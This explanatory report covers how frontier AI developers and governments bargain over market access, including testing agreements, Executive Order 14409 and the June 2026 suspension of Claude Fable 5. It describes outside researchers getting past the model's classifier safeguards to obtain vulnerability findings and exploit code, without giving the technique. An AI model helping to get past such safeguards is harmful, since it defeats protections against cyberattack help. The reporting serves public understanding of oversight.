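# How AI developers negotiate market access with governments

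## What developers and governments bargain over

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models sell them across borders, and governments influence whether and on what terms they can do so. Market access is formal or practical permission to offer a model to users or customers in a country. Practical permission matters because many countries do not license AI models, but a ministry there can still make a launch impossible or unwise. Most of the bargaining concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. A small group of companies builds these, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Governments worry that people could misuse such models, for example in cyberattacks or weapons work, and many also want the models for their own use. Developers want to launch soon, sell widely and accept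 few conditions.

### Forms of market access

The widest form of access is general release, in which anyone who accepts the terms can use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A developer can also release a model only to selected customers, sometimes called trusted partners, who may use it before everyone else. This earns the developer less, but it limits a dangerous capability to known users while the developer tests its safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help.

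A government that buys AI services can stop buying them, as any customer can. In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because of a dispute over military uses, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The order itself did not apply to sales to private customers.

US export rules can apply to a company's own staff as well as its customers abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may have to stop exports through API calls, and that use by a foreign employee or contractor can count as a "deemed export". A company that has built a controlled model into its internal tools could therefore break the rules when foreign staff use them. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic switched the models off for all customers, including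 those in the United States, rather than sort users by nationality.

### What each side can give or withhold

A government's most obvious tool is approval. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes release gate regulation, in which a regulator would look at independent test results and then either authorise the launch or require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Belfield would also let the state approve large training runs in advance and make access to the most advanced chips conditional on compliance. A government can also refuse an export licence, withhold a contract, fine a company or order a service blocked within its borders. It can offer rewards as well. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers who opt in to certification by government-authorised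 private bodies should get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

Lawmakers wrote few of the existing tools with AI in mind. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) criticizes the US government for relying on laws made for other purposes and industries, and export controls fit that description. Elsewhere the tools are often weak. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, and found that only 22% of the provisions it identified are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on its findings. The duties that do exist fall mainly on the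 companies that deploy or buy the models.

Developers can offer governments early access to their models, which officials value highly because they cannot run pre-release tests without it. Ball also lists jobs for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, such as watching for illicit requests, hardening the model against jailbreaks (techniques that get it to respond despite its safeguards) and giving the government usage data for studies of the labour market. Developers can also offer investment. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, expect Britain's Labour government, which has promised the fastest sustained growth in the G7, to avoid strict rules that might put AI investors off. A developer can benefit from a government's hope for investment without making any threats. It can also threaten to delay a launch in one country, leave out some features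 there, or withdraw.

### Outside options and the cost of delay

An outside option is what a party gets if the two sides reach no agreement. A party with a better outside option has to concede less. Without an agreement, a developer usually loses sales for as long as the dispute lasts, so it will give up no more to avoid a delay than the delay would cost it.

Suppose a model earns $20 million a day, and the government wants a new safeguard that would annoy some customers and reduce revenue by 2% over the next 120 days. If the developer refuses, the government will suspend the model for 18 days and then let it back without conditions. (The length is taken from a real suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026.) Refusing would cost 18 × $20 million, or $360 million. The safeguard would cost $400,000 a day, or $48 million over the 120 days. The developer accepts and is $312 million better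 off than if it had refused. It would accept any safeguard that cost less than 15% of revenue over that period, so the government could ask for much more than 2%.

Changing the assumptions changes the answer, sometimes in the firm's favour.

| Hypothetical case | Cost of refusing | Cost of accepting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $360 million | $48 million | Accept |
| A rival keeps 10% of the firm's revenue for the 102 days after the suspension | $564 million | $48 million | Accept |
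| A rival without the safeguard draws away customers, so accepting loses 20% of revenue | $360 million | $480 million | Refuse |
| The government needs the model and gives in after 2 days | $40 million | $48 million | Refuse |

Competition can thus make the firm more eager to settle, because a rival may pick up customers during a suspension. But if the rival is free of the safeguard, settling would put the firm at a disadvantage, so it has a reason to ask that the same rule apply to everyone. If the government depends on the model, the firm also has to judge how long officials can do without it, and the break-even point here is 2.4 days.

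Real stakes can be far larger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day across all its products. Lost revenue overstates lost profit, since an idle model uses less computing power, but it leaves out the damage to investors' confidence. Anthropic had just filed for a stock market listing when the June order arrived, and Fortune (2026) observed that investors might now doubt it could stay at the cutting edge if the government kept singling it out. Its latest funding round at the time had valued it at $965 billion, so a one percent fall would amount to $9.65 billion.

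Governments have outside options too, and often publicise them. Trump's February order came with the words "We don't need it". In June the Department of War, as the US defence department now calls itself, wrote that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). The claim may well be accurate, but the department stood to gain if Anthropic believed it.

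### Market size and the Brussels effect

A country's bargaining power depends heavily on how much the developer sells there. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's listing documents. That third is split among all foreign countries, so most of them can threaten only a small part of the company's revenue.

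A country with 1% of the hypothetical firm's sales might demand the 2% safeguard. Staying out of that country for 120 days would cost the firm $24 million. If the firm had to build the safeguard into the model worldwide, complying would cost $48 million, so it would leave. A bloc with 20% of sales could make the same demand and win, because leaving would cost the firm $480 million. The small country has a much stronger position if the firm can add the safeguard for local users only, which would cost less than half a million dollars.

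Ritchie and colleagues think the United Kingdom faces this risk because its market is limited. Companies may leave if they face requirements they do not already meet, a response known as "regulatory flight". They propose building on commitments developers have already made and on the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems, so that complying in Britain takes little extra work. They think EU rules are more likely than British ones to spread abroad.

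That spread has a name, the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, separate a de facto effect, in which companies sell EU-compliant products elsewhere without having to, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. A company first decides whether the EU is worth staying in. If it stays, it decides whether to sell one product or two. It will sell the EU version everywhere when

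R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

where R₁ and R₂ are its revenues outside the EU from the compliant and the non-compliant version, V₁ and V₂ are the compliance costs that rise with sales of each, F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with the second version, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, is the usual precedent. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a count in which 58% of popular websites gave Americans the European rights both to erase their data and to take it elsewhere.

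For AI, the dispute is mostly about D, the cost of treating markets differently. Schwab and colleagues relay an argument that D is close to zero because a company can keep the same trained model everywhere, giving full risk documentation to European customers and a thinner version to the rest. They also cite a reply that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that model providers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, apply to the model itself. On this view, separate versions would be expensive, and the Code would become a worldwide baseline for its signatories. Meta refused to sign, so even then the baseline would not cover its models.

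Early evidence slightly favours the sceptics. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found GDPR vocabulary throughout model providers' privacy policies, but only France's Mistral referred to the AI Act, in a supplementary document. However, privacy policies are an odd place to look for safety measures, and they would not show a change to a model's training.

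### Regulatory capture and raising rivals' costs

Siegmann and Anderljung also expected companies that comply with EU rules to lobby for similar rules elsewhere. They knew of only one EU regulation, on environmental management, for which anyone had shown this happening, but the motive is clear and economists have studied it for decades.

George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". ProMarket (2021) explains that this happens because a few producers with a lot at stake can coordinate to lobby, pay for campaigns and offer jobs to retired politicians, while consumers are many, poorly informed and unorganised. This is the theory of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler,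 “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase. A stock example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in forty years, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026).

Stigler's rule is too sweeping. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it addresses. Sam Peltzman, another economist in this tradition, offers a milder version that suits AI better, in which useful safety rules can still favour big firms because they can handle the paperwork. His examples, given in Conversable Economist (2022), are drug trials that small innovators struggle to afford and bank safety rules after 2010 that led many smaller banks to exit.

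Companies can capture regulators without corruption. Ball describes regulators who defer to companies simply because the companies know more. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also lists fast innovation and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and frontier AI has all of these conditions.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) introduced a narrower idea about one firm's strategy against others. A firm can gain from a measure that costs it money if the measure costs competitors more. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) showed why this can work better than predatory pricing: the threat is credible, and the strategy can be profitable even if the victim stays in the market. A rule with high fixed costs would put smaller rivals at a disadvantage. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.14% of sales for the hypothetical developer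 above, with $7.3 billion in annual revenue, but 20% for a start-up with $50 million.

This suspicion appears on both the right and the left. On the right, Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business has no need to capture rules it created. On the left, Noah (2026) writes in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* that he wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

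### Other reasons to ask for rules

There are less cynical explanations. Ritchie and colleagues note that regulation can reduce legal uncertainty, remove overlaps and raise public trust. They also cite the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which did lasting damage to trust in nuclear power. By that reasoning, a careful AI company has a commercial interest in restraining a careless one, even if it doesn't want to shut out newcomers.

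Or the companies may believe what they say about the danger. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes the journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, who take Anthropic's and OpenAI's pleas for regulation as an admission that the companies do not trust themselves or each other in an open race. It then suggests that the companies may just want to block new competitors. Ball thought in 2025 that technology firms had rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, and he worried at least as much that lawyers, hospitals and media companies would use an AI regulator to protect themselves from AI.

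A leading firm would ask for rules that bind everyone whether it wanted to keep out competitors or feared the technology, so the request alone is weak evidence of its motive. Its position on who bears the costs is better evidence. A firm that wants a barrier should favour high fixed costs with no exemption for small developers, while one that fears the technology should accept a threshold that covers its own models and exempts start-ups. That threshold has to move over time, because Ball warns that a line drawn at today's frontier will take in smaller firms as capabilities spread.

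A company's actions before any law requires them are also evidence of its motives. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Accepting evaluators unilaterally is some evidence of sincerity. The condition on slowing down doesn't show whether the company is sincere, since slowing down alone would lose it customers whatever its motives.

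A firm that mainly wants certainty should prefer one weak national law to several strong state laws, while a firm worried about catastrophe should refuse that trade. The best evidence of which motive a company has would be the amendments it seeks in private, especially if it publicly praises a bill while working to remove its enforcement clauses.

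## From voluntary testing agreements to Executive Order 14409

No federal statute requires AI developers to show the US government a model before releasing it. Government testing of models before release grew out of voluntary promises that a few companies made in 2023. Three years later, officials were emailing the last large American developer without a testing agreement to press it to sign one.

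### The first promises and agreements

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models for security risks before release, partly with outside experts. The companies faced no penalties for breaking these promises, and the experts did not have to come from the government. In October Biden issued an executive order asking developers to run safety evaluations and report on models with potential military uses, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

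The government's own testing began with agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute. The institute was an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. They did not provide for telling the public about the tests or include other frontier developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

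President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won by building rather than by "hand-wringing about safety." The two agreements outlived the order. The administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI then renegotiated both agreements to fit Trump's priorities.

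### Mythos Preview and the White House

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. Axios describes Mythos as the first model to trigger panic. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it and Chinese developers were trying to catch up, so withholding Mythos could give defenders some time but could not keep such tools rare. The alarm had some basis. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

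The limited release also showed officials the limits of their agreement with Anthropic. The agreement let CAISI examine the company's models, but nothing in its public descriptions gave the government a say in who else would get them. The government also wanted this model for itself, although Trump had claimed in February that it did not need Anthropic's technology. Two months after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use the company's new models.

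Most of the evidence that Mythos changed the White House's position comes from Axios and its unnamed sources. The order Trump eventually signed does not mention Mythos. However, it covers models based only on their cyber capabilities, with no test for biological or chemical weapons, which fits the Axios account.

Around the end of April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans. The New York Times, as relayed by Axios, reported that the White House was considering a working group of executives and officials to design the oversight process, with formal government review among the options. Some officials preferred a system that gave the government first access to new models but no power to block them. People at the leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating to avoid "more draconian steps" and to get tools to defenders sooner,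 though they had an obvious interest in appearing cooperative. A White House official dismissed talk of possible executive orders as speculation.

### The May 2026 agreements

On May 5, while the White House was still drafting the executive order, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, bringing the number of large developers with agreements to five. CAISI did not publish the agreements with its announcement, but NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes their main features.

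CAISI tests models before their public release and may continue testing them afterwards. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. It looks for capabilities that affect national security, and its remit includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. Testers need these versions because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be able to, and someone may later jailbreak or steal it. Staff from other agencies can take part, and an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce gives CAISI regular feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret knowledge of weapons or hacking methods.

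NIST's description includes no minimum testing period and no deadline for handing over a model. Nor does it include a commitment to publish results, so outsiders have little way to tell a thorough test from a hurried one. CAISI does publish some of its work, such as an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download.

There is also no mention of a power to stop a release. NIST expects the tests to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can launch despite an unfavourable result. To prevent that, officials would have to persuade the company or use another law, as the Commerce Department did in June when it issued an export-control directive against two Anthropic models.

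Besides the test results, the government gets a view of how American models compare with foreign ones. The benefits to developers are less obvious. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that rigorous testing was essential to building trust and confidence in AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Customers may well value a government test, although a confidential one gives them little to inspect. Companies also get a main point of contact in Washington with a mandate to help them abroad. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's later name, lists among its duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The office that tests a company's models is therefore also supposed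 to argue the company's case against foreign regulators, which benefits firms that sell worldwide but is an awkward combination of duties.

Cooperation also has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies in the review process Trump set up in June may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and the results of internal red-team exercises. It adds that federal systems holding these details could become a target for hackers.

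### Drafting the order

By the third week of May, the White House had an executive order ready for Trump to sign. Someone leaked the draft, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. The draft invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but called off the signing hours beforehand.

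Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Politico, as relayed by Gizmodo, reported two further explanations. One was that several AI chief executives could not attend the ceremony and would have sent more junior people. The other was that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had served as the administration's AI czar, took the industry's concerns to Trump the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that the companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down to China's benefit, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. Trump's public remarks closely match the China argument, which makes the account about Sacks easier to believe. The scheduling problem may also have been real, but it would not explain why the text changed before Trump signed it.

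Trump also faced pressure from the other direction. His longtime ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had written to urge him to sign, and they wanted more government oversight of frontier models than the draft offered. Some people in the industry had pushed for a 14-day window, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm that compared the two versions. BGR does not name them, so the evidence for the 14-day request is weaker than the evidence for the 90 days in the draft.

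Trump signed the order privately on June 2, with a window of up to 30 days. If the industry had asked for 14, it got about four-fifths of the reduction it wanted. The other notable change BGR found was that consultation with NIST now went through the Secretary of Commerce. The clause disclaiming any licensing requirement was identical in the May draft, so Sacks's reported fear of a compulsory system produced a shorter window but no new protection in the text. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vance, called the result "a minor win for the tech industry" and suggested that Sacks had won the delay but lost the larger fight.

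The length of the window matters because a developer usually expects a new model to earn more than the one it replaces. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day. The developer would lose that amount for each day the government's tests delayed the release, and the length of the delay would depend on whether the tests ran alongside work the developer would be doing anyway, such as 20 days of its own final safety testing.

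| Government window | Revenue lost if the whole window delays the launch | Revenue lost if 20 days overlap with the developer's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $70 million | None |
| 30 days | $150 million | $50 million |
| 90 days | $450 million | $350 million |

In this hypothetical case, a 14-day window would cost the developer nothing if the government got the model early enough. A 90-day window would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars even with good planning, so a company could sincerely support testing and still argue hard over the length of the window.

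### What Section 3 provides

Section 3 is the part of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that concerns market access. It put three bodies in charge of developing a test for AI models and a voluntary framework for sharing them: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence service; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had 60 days, until August 1, to do so. The section does not mention CAISI, which had done the testing until then, and gives CAISI's parent, NIST, only a consulting role.

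The test is a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, the order's term for a model subject to the review process. The order itself contains no number or definition. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance how close its next model is to the threshold.

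The NSA director decides which models are over the classified threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. A developer can ask for a determination while a model is in development, but the order provides no appeal and states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency normally publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before adopting it. Classification strengthens the objection, since outsiders could not comment usefully on a threshold they are not allowed to see.

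Once a model has the designation, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner. Release to these partners comes before general release, but many summaries mistakenly describe the period as 30 days before public release. Gizmodo made the same mistake with the May draft, saying that its 90 days ran up to the models' "wider release", although the full text below that description has them ending at the planned release to "other trusted partners".

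The partner stage can delay public release by weeks. If a developer gives the government a covered model on September 1 and allows the full 30 days, it can pass the model to a bank and a power company on October 1. If it then gives them six weeks to find and repair flaws in their systems, the public gets the model on November 12, 72 days after the government did. Section 3 doesn't limit the length of the partner stage, so the cut from 90 days to 30 did not guarantee an earlier public launch. It also has no rule for a developer that wants to skip the partner stage and release to everyone at once. The words "up to" also allow a developer to offer the government only a few days, or none.

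The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, but their interests overlap only in part. A developer would probably like to start with large customers who will pay well and report problems competently. However, an earlier section of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which have weak defences and small budgets, get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Early access is also worth money, because a company that can search its software for flaws a month before its competitors is safer for that month. The order has no criteria for choosing among applicants and no procedure for resolving disagreements between the developer and the government.

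The last clause provides that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It limits only what officials may do under that section. Section 5 preserves every power that departments already hold under other laws, including the Commerce Department's export-control powers, which the department used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reads the clause too broadly, as ruling out an "FDA for AI", a body that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

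The NYU centre argues more persuasively that the section lays the groundwork for a mandatory system anyway. A licensing authority would need a way to tell which models are dangerous enough to require a licence, and the benchmark could provide one. Congress would then only have to add the obligation. Both the NYU centre, which welcomes this prospect, and Sacks, who reportedly feared it, saw the voluntary scheme as a possible first step.

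For now, the scheme depends on developers' consent. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) says it will have gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order provided no new funding, and CRS finds it unclear who will do the technical work of building the benchmark. The agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House had still not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

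The government can also encourage developers to participate by being a customer for their models. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A developer that has shown its model to the NSA may find it easier to sell to these agencies, though neither the order nor the memorandum guarantees this.

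### Pressure on Meta

Meta had joined the 2023 promises but had no CAISI agreement when Trump signed the order. Three weeks later, the New York Times reported that the administration was pressing Meta to submit its most capable models for review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, calls Meta the only major US developer that had not agreed to such a review. According to Herald Business, the administration applied the pressure through confidential emails, and the Times relied on several anonymous sources. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted their latest models to CAISI.

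Meta's position had become harder to maintain for reasons that have little to do with the text of any agreement. A company that stays out of testing draws little attention when only two of six take part, but when the other five do, it has to explain itself to customers and reporters. The five also have a reason to want it in, since a rival that skips the tests may be able to launch sooner. And the emails became public less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had shown, with the export-control directive, that it could take a model off the market without any agreement. Meta would have thought of this even if officials didn't mention it.

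Meta did not defend staying out of the CAISI testing agreements. It answered, "We hope to sign the agreement soon", which Hale (2026) used as his headline on June 24. In early August, Meta attended a White House meeting at which the companies present agreed to the new framework for reviewing frontier models, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Meta thus accepted government review in principle, but that framework comes from the executive order and is separate from a CAISI testing agreement. There appears to be no public confirmation that Meta has signed a CAISI agreement like those of its five rivals.

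CAISI has changed since those companies signed. In September Trump told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its officials have also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to unnamed sources in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If they are right, political staff may now see the unreleased models and test results that companies agreed to share with a technical agency.

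## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreign nationals use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement. Anthropic had launched the models that same week. It withdrew them worldwide within hours of the department's notice and restored them on July 1, after adding a safeguard and promising to cooperate more closely with the government.

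### The launch on June 9

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which it had shared Mythos Preview in April. Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error.

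Anthropic told officials about the launch several times beforehand and they did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had also helped Anthropic's teams attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

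Anthropic and the administration were already in dispute over who could use Mythos. According to a Washington Post account relayed in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm's access once the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, the jailbreak gave officials grounds for a step that some of them already wanted.

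### Amazon's report and the directive

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of the launch and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

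Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that deadline.

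In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) carried. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

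### Eighteen days of talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. David Sacks, who still advised the administration, wrote that weekend that the issue "should be easily resolved". By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. If those accounts are right, the government later made a large concession by accepting a classifier aimed mainly at one technique.

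Congress had little part in the talks. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. They wanted answers by June 26.

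On that date Lutnick partly relented. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An annex to the letter listed the partners, which Bove (2026) numbers at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The permission also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because the government could choose its users. Fable 5, which was open to anyone, stayed offline for another few days.

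Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

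### How serious was the jailbreak?

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how someone could exploit the flaw. They disagree about how much this would help an attacker. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a legal analysis by Rozenshtein (2026), reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes the workaround as opening the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

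To test this, Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If these results are right, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable was withdrawn, including from Kimi, whose developer the Commerce Department cannot order to stop offering it.

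Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts mostly sided with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents of Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shared with her. According to GeekWire, Andrew Morris of GreyNoise Intelligence said the report showed Fable finding bugs in at least four programs, which he considered far from dangerous information. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

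The comparison with weaker models covers only what Amazon's researchers got from Fable, and a determined attacker might have taken the same approach further. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. It also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's paraphrase is accurate, the department's technical staff had a higher opinion of the original safeguards than its secretary did.

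Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish the basis for this suspicion, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in its talks with the company.

The charge of recklessness is mainly about how Anthropic responded to the warning. Sacks wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. Both statements could be true if Amodei was willing to work on a fix but wanted to keep Fable available in the meantime. This is consistent with Politico's reporting, summarised by Nolan, that Amodei argued the bypass was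 narrow and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

An official said Anthropic had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat that day and could not be reached. Anthropic's side denies that there was a retreat and says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

The timing helps Anthropic's case somewhat. Anthropic needed up to 18 days to train a classifier that satisfied the government, so on June 12 withdrawing the models was the only thing it could have done within 90 minutes. But it could have voluntarily paused Fable for a few days, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that fixing the problem or pausing access would have prevented the directive. In hindsight, a short pause would probably have hurt Anthropic less than the suspension did, though Anthropic could not have known that, and agreeing would have shown officials that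 a phone call was enough to remove its main product.

### Amazon's interests

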